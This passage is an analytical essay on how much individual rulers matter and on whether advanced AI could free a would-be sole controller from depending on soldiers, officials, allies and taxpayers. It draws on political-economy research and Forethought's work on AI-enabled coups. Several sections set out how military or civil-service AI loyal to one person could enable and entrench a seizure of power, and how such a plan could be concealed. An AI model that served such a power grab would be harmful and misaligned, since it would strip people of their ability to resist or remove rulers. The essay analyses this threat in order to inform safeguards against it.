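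$$\theta = \frac{1.47}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

Suppose the same small elite picks both rulers and prefers people of similar outlook, so that ρ, the correlation between successive leaders, is 0.5. Then θ is about 2.1 points. If ρ is 0.8, θ is about 3.3 points. θ is lowest, at 1.04 points, if every leader is the exact opposite of the last, but Jones and Olken think a positive correlation is more likely.

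These larger numbers are consistent with the same typical gap in growth between a ruler and his successor, $\theta\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which is about 2.1 points whatever ρ is because Jones and Olken measured that gap. The correlation matters for predicting what would happen if somebody from outside the elite took over, because the typical gap between two unrelated leaders is $\theta\sqrt{2}$, which is larger when ρ is higher.

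| ρ | θ (points of growth a year) | Typical gap between unrelated leaders |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

If two people from the same circle are competing to control advanced AI, their similarity limits how much it matters who wins, and the original estimate needs no correction for this. But it could be much too low if an outsider might win.

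The correct ρ is unknown and hard to guess from a ruler's background, since Mao and Deng belonged to the same party for decades and then ran the economy in nearly opposite ways. Easterly and Pennings assume each leader's quality is drawn independently. They treat any tendency of a country to have good or bad leaders as a feature of its institutions and leave correlation between leaders' quality to later work.

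Their figures allow a rough check. If all of a country's rulers resembled one another, some countries would grow persistently faster than others, and the standard deviation of those differences would be at least $\theta\sqrt{\rho}$ unless something else offset them. If ρ is 0.8, that minimum is 2.9 points. But Easterly and Pennings estimate lasting differences between countries in the same region at only about 1 point from all causes combined. To stay within that limit, ρ could be no more than about 0.3 and θ no more than about 1.8.

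So 0.5 and 0.8 look too high as worldwide averages. They could still be right for particular successions, such as a dictator handing power to a protégé, because the check assumes that the likeness lasts through all of a country's rulers.

### Growth that exists only on paper

Growth figures come from governments, and autocrats can punish statisticians who report bad news. Stalin had the officials in charge of the 1937 Soviet census executed after they counted fewer people than he expected.

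The economist Luis Martinez looked for evidence of such pressure by comparing official growth figures with satellite images of night-time light in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 (*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, 2022). Places with more economic activity generally give off more light at night, and a finance ministry can't easily fake that. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and Martinez estimates that they overstate annual growth by about 35 percent. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government reporting 2.7 percent growth when the true rate is 2 percent.

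How this affects estimates of rulers' influence depends on how the governments lie. Suppose every autocracy reports 1.35 times its true growth every year. Jones and Olken's $J$ wouldn't change, because it is a ratio and the exaggeration would raise its numerator and denominator by the same proportion. The evidence that autocrats matter would be just as strong, but correcting for the exaggeration would reduce the estimated size of their effect from 2.1 points to about 1.6.

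It would make little sense for autocrats to exaggerate by multiplying every growth figure, though, since that would turn a 2 percent recession into a 2.7 percent one. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2017) found more exaggeration in years of low growth and before elections. Exaggeration of this sort hides bad rulers' results, so the estimate of autocrats' influence would be too low. If one autocrat achieves 4 percent growth and reports it honestly, while another achieves nothing and reports 2 percent, the reported difference between them is half the real one.

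A change of ruler can also appear to affect growth when real growth hasn't changed. Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024), in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*, point out that a regime which always overstates its GDP by the same proportion still reports the right growth rate. The reported rate is wrong when that proportion changes. If a dictator overstates GDP by 20 percent and an honest successor phases out the overstatement over five years, reported growth will be about 3.6 points a year too low. Jones and Olken's method would count this as a large leader effect.

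It isn't clear which of these errors is largest in Jones and Olken's sample, and most of the deaths they studied came before Martinez's satellite data begin. Martinez says in an interview that autocracies mostly inflate public investment and government consumption, and leave trade figures alone because outsiders can check them (Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*). That casts more doubt on Jones and Olken's mixed results for government spending than on their results for trade. The study of monarchs doesn't have this problem, since neighbours would have noticed if a king claimed land he didn't hold.

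### Leaders who skip the vetting

How much successive leaders resemble each other depends partly on how an organization picks them, and Mukunda's theory starts from this point. Large organizations often evaluate candidates for years or decades and discard the unusual ones. In *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda calls leaders who come through such a process "filtered". Unfiltered leaders have skipped it, so they may be very different from the people who would otherwise have got the job.

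Mukunda adds that an unusual leader will have a large effect only if constraints inside and outside the organization are also weak. Otherwise, the leader will end up doing what a typical leader would do. In Jones and Olken's terms, vetting reduces the spread of leaders' quality and raises the correlation in quality between leaders, while constraints reduce θ.

Mukunda tested the theory by classifying US presidents according to whether they had spent eight years in national elected office before becoming president, then comparing the result with historians' rankings. Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, report that seven of the top ten were unfiltered, including Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt, as were eight of the bottom ten, including Warren Harding, Franklin Pierce and Andrew Johnson. The theory predicts both results, because an unfiltered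 leader could be either superb or dreadful.

Those counts prove little by themselves. Mukunda found that 15 of these 20 presidents were unfiltered, but if three-quarters of all presidents had been unfiltered, one would expect 15 even if vetting made no difference. His formal test is more convincing because it examines whether performance varied more among unfiltered presidents, as the theory predicts. He reports very strong support for that prediction.

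A crisis could also explain both a president's lack of vetting and his extreme ranking. Voters may turn to outsiders in a crisis, and a crisis gives any president more opportunity to succeed or fail memorably. Lincoln took office as the country was breaking apart, and Roosevelt during the Depression. Historians' rankings measure how well a president did, not how much better or worse someone else would have done. And with only a few dozen presidents, moving the eight-year line could change the result.

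Five of the 15 unfiltered presidents in the two groups were vice-presidents who took over when a president died: John Tyler, Millard Fillmore, Andrew Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt and Calvin Coolidge. These cases are helpful because the men did not become president by being elected to deal with a crisis. Four of them are in the bottom ten and one is in the top ten, which fits the theory, though five cases are too few to establish much.

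Mukunda also examined eight leaders from dictatorships, armed forces, business and science with a reputation for great influence, and classified all eight as unfiltered. O'Reilly's *Beyond Politics*, a preview of one chapter of Mukunda's book, lists four of them, including Jamie Dimon, who saved the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Albert Dunlap, who destroyed the appliance maker Sunbeam. But choosing people already known for their influence repeats the mistake of reasoning from famous tyrants. It leaves out unfiltered admirals and chief executives who changed nothing, and there may have been hundreds of them.

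### Presidents, generals and founders

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the people most likely to seize power with AI's help. These groups have gone through very different amounts of vetting.

Heads of state vary most in how tightly they are selected. Whitford and Elkind describe the selection of US presidents as loose and that of Singapore's government as tight. Tight selection doesn't always favour the qualities the public would want. Alvarez and colleagues describe how Chinese local officials, who must meet growth targets to earn promotion, falsify figures to do so. Leaders who rise through such a system may well resemble one another, but one trait they share could be a willingness to falsify figures.

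Armed forces vet their officers thoroughly, but only for military command. The US Army promoted both Ulysses Grant and Dwight Eisenhower to its highest ranks, yet Mukunda counts both as unfiltered presidents, with Eisenhower in his top ten and Grant in his bottom ten. A general who used AI to seize a government would likewise not have been vetted for running one.

Founders of AI companies have had the least vetting of all, at least for the top job. Nobody appoints a founder, and Whitford and Elkind classify venture capitalists' assessment of entrepreneurs as loose selection, in contrast to the long internal competition at General Electric. Public shareholders might later replace a founder, but many founders arrange to keep most of the votes, usually through more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon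 Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes how two bodies divide control. A trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so public shareholders can't outvote it. The sale went ahead in November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

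No founder can direct the special share's votes alone. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, so at least four of the seven must agree now. The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, and if only three were left, two would still have to agree.

The trust's influence is also indirect. The trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

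Vetting was therefore weak for the people now in charge of Anthropic. It would probably be stronger for a later chief executive, because a board would have to choose that person. How much the leader matters depends on who would lead instead. Anthropic's seven founders probably agree about a lot, so replacing one with another might change little. Replacing one with the head of a rival company or a government official could change much more.

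To become sole controller, one of the founders would have to get past the other six, the trust, the board and the government. A president who cancelled elections or a general who led a coup would also have to get past people whose job was to select or restrain leaders. Anyone who succeeded would have skipped at least the last round of vetting, so Mukunda's theory suggests that they would be unusual. The argument is weaker for someone who gained control legally, such as a head of state whom a legislature put in charge of a national AI project.

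### From few constraints to none

Jones and Olken found strong effects among autocrats who had no political parties to deal with, and Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability mattered mainly where constraints were weak. If this pattern extends beyond the rulers they studied, a ruler with no constraints at all would have the most influence.

Every ruler in these studies faced some constraints. Charles I had the lowest possible rating for constraints after he dissolved parliament, but eleven years later he had to recall it because he needed money for a war, and in 1649 his opponents beheaded him. Jones and Olken begin their paper by quoting a boast from Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who ruled Côte d'Ivoire for 33 years: "I do not share my decisions". In 1990 protests pushed him into allowing opposition parties. The scales measure formal limits on a ruler, so even a ruler with the lowest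 score could be constrained by creditors, crowds and armies.

These results also don't give us much to extrapolate from. For autocrats with and without parties, Jones and Olken give the probability that chance would produce their results, but they don't estimate how large the effects were. Any such estimate would be imprecise for the autocrats without parties, because with only nine deaths, chance alone would put $J$ anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 in 95 percent of samples. The contrast between the two groups is also weaker when Jones and Olken ignore the first two years after each death. The probability rises from 0.001 to 0.010 for autocrats without parties and falls from 0.602 to 0.185 for those with them.

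Countries that constrain their rulers weakly often vet them poorly too. Jones and Olken warn that autocracies and democracies differ in how they choose leaders, how easily they remove bad ones, and how far they restrain them, and that these differences are hard to separate. Some of the apparent effect of having no parliament may come from the unusual people who end up ruling countries without one. That part of the effect wouldn't apply to a sole controller from a narrow and carefully vetted group.

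The poorest countries don't fit the pattern. Most of their leaders were autocrats, but the leaders' deaths had no detectable effect. If this is because their states were weak, then a ruler's influence requires both freedom from checks and a capable state, and giving the ruler of a weak state more freedom would add little to that influence.

The closest precedent for a sole controller would be an autocrat in a rich country with an effective government. Jones and Olken's sample contains only one autocrat from a high-income country.

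A straight-line projection could therefore be too low or too high. If AI gave one person complete freedom and enormous capacity, the two might multiply, producing far more influence than projected. Influence might also level off, because some results depend on things no ruler controls, such as how quickly a new technology can work.

The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that removing the institutions that can block a ruler's orders probably makes it matter more who the ruler is, as long as the government can carry out those orders. This is a good reason to expect a sole controller to matter more than a prime minister with equally capable AI, but we can't calculate from it how much more.

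## Could AI free a ruler from depending on soldiers, officials and allies?

When Charles I governed without parliament, no institution could formally block his orders, but he still needed sheriffs to collect his taxes and soldiers to fight for him. Dictators since then have also needed people, who can refuse an order, carry it out badly, demand payment for it or join a plot. AI might remove some of these limits much sooner than others.

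### What support costs

The best-known account of how rulers use rewards to keep support is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. Rulers can reward supporters with private benefits, such as cash, or public goods that everyone can use, such as roads.

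Suppose a dictator collects $1 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A challenger offers to split the first year's revenue among these supporters, which comes to $1 million each. But once in power, the challenger can pick any 1,000 people from the selectorate, so a supporter who defects gives up a safe place under the present dictator for only a 1 percent chance of being paid after the first year.

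Let $R$ be the revenue, $W$ the size of the coalition, $S$ the size of the selectorate and $\delta$ the value today of a dollar due next year. Supporters stay loyal if their yearly pay $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{R}{W} + \delta\,\frac{W}{S}\,\frac{x}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of staying on the payroll indefinitely. The right side is the challenger's first payment plus a small chance of later ones. The cheapest total bill that keeps everyone loyal is

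$$Wx = R\,\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta W/S}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, this is about $101 million, or $101,000 per supporter, and the dictator keeps the other $899 million. If he needed half the selectorate, he would have to spend $182 million in total, because his supporters would be harder to replace.

This simplified version leaves out public goods, which matter more as the coalition grows. Suppose a $300 million road network is worth $2,000 to each person. With 1,000 supporters, the roads give them only $2 million of benefit in total, so the dictator would do better to hand out the $300 million in cash. With a million supporters, the benefit rises to $2 billion, and building the roads is better than handing out cash. The theory therefore predicts that rulers who need many supporters will govern more for the public's benefit.

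Bueno de Mesquita gives the example of Leopold II, who as king of the Belgians needed the cooperation of an elected parliament. Belgium prospered under him and passed social reforms. In the Congo, which he held as his own property, his agents used forced labour, mutilation and killing to extract rubber. Leopold ruled both places, so the contrast doesn't come from a difference between rulers, though racism and distance probably explain part of it.

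### Allies who can remove a ruler

Supporters can demand more money from a ruler, but they can also remove him. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 leaders for whom he could establish what had happened. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

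Svolik traces these betrayals to the lack of any independent authority that could enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. If the dictator takes more power than they agreed to, their only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. Because a rebellion might fail, allies may let a small power grab pass. Each successful grab makes a later rebellion harder. A few dictators gain so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them, and Svolik calls these rulers established autocrats. Stalin became one through the purges of the 1930s. Mao listened to interests within his regime until 1958 and then overrode them.

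Some rulers have stopped depending on their inner circle, but even they needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. Soldiers were the most dangerous of these people, because an army strong enough to crush a ruler's opponents can also overthrow the ruler, or demand concessions for not doing so. Svolik cites the Egyptian army's commercial empire as an example of such concessions. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had taken power by removing his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped, which made it less of a threat to him but also less useful.

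### Why threatened rulers hire mediocre people

A ruler choosing ministers faces the same problem Ben Ali had with his army. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* analyzes this problem, and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a dictator chooses a chief minister, or vizier, whom plotters may later try to recruit. An able vizier is more dangerous because he can judge which plots are likely to succeed.

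For example, suppose that keeping his post is worth 100 to a vizier, a successful plot would bring him 150, and a failed one would mean death, which counts as zero. Half of all plots are strong, with a 90 percent chance of success if he joins, and the rest are weak, with a 10 percent chance. A mediocre vizier can't tell which are strong, so joining a plot gives him a 50 percent chance of 150. That is worth 75, less than his post, so he stays loyal. An able vizier can see that joining a strong plot is worth 135 and joining a weak one is worth 15, so he joins only the strong ones.

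If plots always fail without the vizier's help, plotters who approach an able vizier bring the dictator down 45 percent of the time. A dictator who faces one plot every fifty years then has a risk of under 1 percent a year of being overthrown, and good government may be worth that risk. If he faces a plot every other year, the risk rises to more than 22 percent, and an incompetent vizier is safer. Promises and threats don't fully solve the problem, because the dictator may break his promises and can't punish anyone after he has fallen.

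In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model" and warns against using such models for precise forecasts. The model still explains why insecure rulers may prefer mediocre staff even when they know the drawbacks.

The harm from favoring loyalty over competence can also grow over time. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression and bad decisions can reinforce each other. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but worse off if he does, so he puts even more weight on loyalty and less on competence. Egorov and Sonin cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivization as disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent.

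### How soldiers choose sides

A disloyal vizier still needs the army's support, or at least its inaction. In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

Suppose an officer thinks the plotters will win with probability $q$, and he would lose 10 by ending up on the losing side. His expected loss is $10(1-q)$ if he joins the plot and $10q$ if he stays with the government. He should join if $q$ is above one half, even if he prefers the government, because his own choice will hardly affect who wins.

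Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They often seize a radio station, because officers who hear a broadcast know that the others have heard it too. They may also call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone has agreed to the coup and wait to see whether anyone objects. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook's review of the book. Senior officers are better placed to do it, which may be why their coups succeed more often.

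A coup's success doesn't depend only on expectations. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes an attempted coup in Ghana in 1967 in which the plotters gained control of the messages going out, but the coup collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

Romania in 1989 shows that a ruler can fall when the army refuses to use force for him. After riots in the city of Timișoara, Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed, he ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. Svolik recounts that as protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

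The soldiers may have refused out of conscience, or because they saw that the regime was losing. The timing fits Singh's theory, since the army had used force before it stopped. Either way, Ceaușescu's orders had no effect once soldiers stopped carrying them out. Even a popular uprising can depend on the army, so counting only the dictators whom insiders removed understates how much rulers depend on the people under them.

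### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and allies. If robots can do everything soldiers do and AI can do officials' work, a ruler could replace both with systems that obey only him. The argument holds only if the systems do what he wants, which is a separate problem.

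AI might free a ruler from depending on soldiers and officials without anyone openly planning a dictatorship. In one scenario, a government hurries to buy military robots during a crisis with a rival power. Its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. In another, a popular president orders AI for the civil service that prioritizes presidential directives and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, which leaves more posts for AI to fill.

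A fully automated army of this kind would not have refused Ceaușescu's orders. It would also have no reason to ask for a share of the economy, and a ruler could make it as strong as he liked without fearing, as Ben Ali did, that it might turn on him. He would also no longer have to choose between loyal ministers and competent ones. An AI minister might be excellent at judging which plots were likely to succeed, but plotters would have nothing to offer it if it had no ambitions of its own.

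AI could also let rulers do more with the powers they already have. Governments often leave laws unenforced because they lack staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce these laws selectively against opponents, or watch far more people than human officials could. This increase in state capacity would matter even to a ruler whose officials had always obeyed him.

The same technology could make coups harder. A human officer may abandon the government because he thinks everyone else is about to. Machines that followed the constitution whatever others did would not switch sides because a general broadcast a false claim that others had joined him. Much depends on whom the machines obey, so Forethought recommends that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

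### Gaining power, keeping it and using it

A ruler doesn't need to replace everyone to take power. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other forces didn't intervene. In a 2025 episode of the AXRP podcast, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

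Keeping power takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because people in many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed. The officers had enough force to take over, but they couldn't run the country without cooperation. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this, because a ruler could use it to replace the people who would not cooperate.

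This would also affect the allies who helped him take power. In most dictatorships they remain a threat to the ruler, so he has to keep sharing power or money with them. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) list some of the ways, including legislatures, cabinet posts for several ethnic groups and deals for regional autonomy. Forethought argues that with an AI workforce, a ruler could replace even his closest allies and then act entirely as he wished.

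A ruler might find it easiest to replace his officers with obedient machines soon after taking power. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, studied military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003. She argues that a coup, successful or failed, temporarily leaves elites less able to coordinate against the dictator, which gives him a chance to strengthen his position. Past rulers who purged their officers had to find new ones, who could become dangerous in turn, but a ruler with obedient machines would not need new officers.

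A ruler may be safe from his allies and still need engineers, doctors and tax inspectors to do anything ambitious. AI could therefore protect him from a coup years before it lets him run a country without its people. Davidson also expects a ruler with a robot army to avoid unnecessary force, because he would still benefit if people saw his rule as legitimate.

### Would people let themselves be replaced?

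Automating an army takes time, because armies buy equipment slowly and established suppliers resist competition. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked Hadshar about this, she replied that governments can move fast when they feel threatened, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in four or five years. She finds slow procurement more worrying than reassuring, because an army with little experience of vetting AI might have to adopt it in a hurry. She also points out that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army.

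That last point is convincing about seizing power but much less so about ruling afterwards. Partial automation could even raise the pay of each person the dictator still needs. Suppose AI cuts the number of supporters he needs from 1,000 to ten. A challenger could now offer each of the ten $100 million, so the dictator's total bill falls only from $101 million to $100 million, and each supporter's pay rises from about $101,000 to $10 million a year. In this model, the dictator saves most of the money only when he needs nobody at all.

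The last people a ruler still needed would probably include those who install, test and repair the machines. Davidson thinks that people who handle procurement and set up the software would be better placed than admirals to redirect a robot army. He also expects a real automated force to contain hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. An AI company might find it too hard to gain secret control of all of them. A president could demand control openly, but then the engineers would know what they were building. Svolik quotes Machiavelli's warning that emperors who corrupted soldiers to gain power became hostages to them. A ruler with a robot army might similarly be hostage to its technicians for a time.

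Forethought replies that AI will eventually do the technicians' work too, including developing new AI, which could leave only a few leaders with access to the best systems. If that is right, the technicians have leverage only while the systems still depend on them. They would need to use it during that time, perhaps by insisting that several people approve any change to the chain of command.

A ruler could also lose his allies' support before the machines arrive if they learn that he plans to replace them. Suppose the dictator's 1,000 supporters learn that this will happen at the end of the year. They can no longer expect future pay, so he would have to match the challenger's offer of $1 million each immediately, which would take his entire revenue.

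A ruler who planned to replace his soldiers and officials with AI would have good reason to hide the plan or give another explanation. He could present each purchase of drones as a response to a foreign threat, and each cut in staff as a way to save money. In Svolik's account, a dictator becomes an established autocrat through a similar series of small power grabs. No general would want to be the first to object if the others might stay silent. A challenger might also have the same technology, in which case he would replace the generals who switched to his side.

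An interviewer asked Hadshar why the many powerful people who would lose out could not stop others from gaining power. She answered that events might move too fast for existing institutions, and people might not understand what was happening, especially if those gaining power had the best AI. She added that companies and countries are already racing for an advantage in AI, even though almost nobody wants the extreme outcome. Forethought is somewhat more hopeful that powerful people could protect one another by agreeing on safeguards early, before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power.

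Svolik's count gives some support to that hope, since insiders removed more than twice as many dictators as all the other causes in his data combined. But the count covers only dictators who fell, so it doesn't show how often insiders tried and failed. Svolik thinks it is unusual for a dictator to escape his allies completely, though it happens in all kinds of dictatorship. Allies would probably stop many attempts to replace them with AI, but they would be much less likely to stop every one, particularly where the ruler had already weakened them before AI was available.

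### Which rulers would gain the most influence

A ruler like Stalin after the purges would gain least from no longer needing a coalition, because his inner circle already could not threaten him. AI would help him mainly by providing soldiers who could not refuse orders and more capable officials. Presidents and party-backed dictators would gain more freedom, because other people still block many of their decisions. If a dictator could govern without his party, his influence would probably grow to resemble that of autocrats without parties, which Jones and Olken found to be stronger.

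Rulers of poor countries might gain the most capacity from AI, if weak governments are what has limited their influence. AI could give such a ruler a competent civil service in a few years, although he would depend on whoever supplied the AI.

Reigns would also last longer. If each cause of removal were an independent risk that stayed the same from year to year, eliminating removal by insiders would make the average time until someone forced a dictator out about three times as long:

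$$\frac{303}{303-205}\approx 3.1$$

If loyal machines also prevented every uprising and every forced move to democracy, only 36 of the 303 removals would remain, and the time before removal would be more than eight times as long. These figures exaggerate the effect on actual reigns, because dictators also die naturally or leave office by constitutional means.

Even a threefold increase would matter a lot. An autocrat one standard deviation above average adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, the country would be about 23 percent richer than under an average autocrat, and after thirty years it would be about 87 percent richer if the effect lasted. An autocrat one standard deviation below average would hold the country back for just as long.

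A ruler without a coalition would also have less reason to govern well. In selectorate theory, rulers provide public goods because they need the support of people who benefit from those goods. Leopold had to satisfy a parliament in Belgium but far fewer people in the Congo. A ruler who needed no supporters could build roads or neglect them without risking his position, so how he governed would depend much more on what he wanted.

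## Could AI free a ruler from needing workers and taxpayers?

Even a ruler whom nobody could overthrow has needed other people to produce his food, weapons and money. If his policies ruined those people, he had less to spend on whatever he wanted. If machines did this work instead, he would no longer depend on those people, but he would depend on the machines and everything they need to run.

### Why a ruler stops short of taking everything

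In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed the people there heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains why. A roving bandit takes all he can, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A "stationary bandit," who robs the same people every year, does better by taking only part of what they produce, since people who keep some of it have a reason to produce more.

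Suppose a country would produce $100 million a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax cuts output by $1 million. At a tax rate of $t$, the ruler collects, in millions of dollars,

$$R = 100\,t\,(1-t)$$

If the ruler sets the tax rate at 100 percent, nobody works and he collects nothing. He collects the most, $25 million, at a rate of 50 percent. If he raised the rate to 52 percent, output would fall from $50 million to $48 million and he would collect slightly less.

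The tax rate also determines how much the ruler will do for the public. At 50 percent, he receives half of any extra output, so he will build a $10 million road if it adds more than $20 million to output. He will not build one that adds $15 million, even though the country would gain from it. McGuire and Olson later formalized this argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996).

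This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to last. Suppose a mill is worth $1 million and pays him $50,000 a year in tax. If he could seize it and sell it for that much, he would make more than by taxing it unless he expected to rule for at least twenty more years, even ignoring interest. AI that protected him from coups could therefore make him treat property owners better, as long as his income still came from them.

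*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's theory treats rulers as something like profit-maximizers, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. This is a fair objection to any prediction that dictators will govern sensibly. But Olson himself thinks autocrats harm their countries most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, all of which require resources.

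### Strikes and revolts

People who produce a ruler's income can stop producing it. In the example above, a month-long general strike would cost the ruler about $2 million, a twelfth of his yearly revenue.

Revolts are harder to organize than the number of unhappy people would suggest. Suppose overthrowing a dictator would be worth $10,000 to each of a million people. If one more protester raises the chance of success by one in a million, that protester's expected gain is one cent, and the risk is prison or death. Olson concludes that resolute autocrats can survive even when they inflict terrible suffering. People do sometimes overcome this problem. Of the dictators' removals whose causes Svolik could establish, about a fifth came from uprisings or public pressure for democracy. But the difficulty of organizing revolts meant that the public was often a weak check on rulers even before AI.

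Hadshar argues that if machines did all economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings would stop mattering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI could let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it grew.

The word "all" matters in Hadshar's argument. If machines did 98 percent of a country's work but only people could repair the power stations, a strike by the repairers could stop nearly everything. But most workers would lose their leverage well before the last few did.

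### What happens when rulers live on oil

The closest historical test is rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a natural resource, usually oil, instead of from taxing what their people produce. Suppose the ruler in the tax example finds such a resource, and then a disastrous policy halves what his people produce. His tax revenue still falls from $25 million to $12.5 million, but the more he earns from the resource, the less the loss matters to him.

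| Resource income ($ million) | Total income before the disaster ($ million) | Share of income he loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50% |
| 25 | 50 | 25% |
| 975 | 1,000 | 1.25% |

Rulers with oil do seem harder to remove. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. One analysis he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil harms democracy. He reports that from 1960 to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy.

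Such comparisons can mislead, because oil countries differ from others in many ways. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) instead follows 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. It measures democracy on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers elections, voting rights and freedom of expression and association. Before the peak, these countries' scores moved in line with the average trend for the group. Afterwards they began to rise, and fifteen years after the peak they were about 0.09 above that trend. The timing of a peak depends on conditions at many oil fields and is hard to foresee, so rulers are unlikely to have prepared for it.

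The figures also fit the idea that money was the cause. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 percent of GDP. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Democracy rose more in countries that peaked after 1980, by about 13 points. It rose even more among the biggest producers, by about 20 points, though there were only six of them and the difference from smaller producers could be due to chance.

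This doesn't prove that needing taxpayers made the rulers more accountable. A ruler who loses oil money also has less to spend on soldiers and supporters. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that oil helps dictatorships survive by protecting them from rival autocratic groups, and that it raises military spending, which may deter coups. Part of oil's effect therefore seems to come from paying for loyalty. A ruler with obedient machines would need to buy less loyalty, so studies of oil may overstate how much AI income alone would add to his security.

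The evidence on repression is mixed. *A political economy of human rights* argues that a government loses less by abusing its citizens if it doesn't rely on them for revenue. In its statistical comparison of countries, widespread repression is more likely where governments earn more from oil and gas. But Andersen and colleagues found no change in killings and torture by government agents in the first years after the peak, although revenue was already falling. Repression dropped only after about ten years, following a large rise in electoral competition. If the need for taxpayers had restrained rulers directly, repression would likely have dropped sooner.

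### The dispute over whether oil causes autocracy

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no sign that oil prevented democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries could not distort the result.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that countries with and without substantial oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the others, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. Andersen and Ross think the difference emerged because governments began to receive more of the oil money. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalized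 the industry or forced better terms on the companies. A later reanalysis by Lall, which filled in missing data statistically, supports their conclusion.

Another possibility is that autocrats extract more oil. Ross replies that companies tend to avoid undemocratic and violent countries, so autocracies should appear to have less oil than they do. This would make oil's effect harder to detect rather than create a false one.

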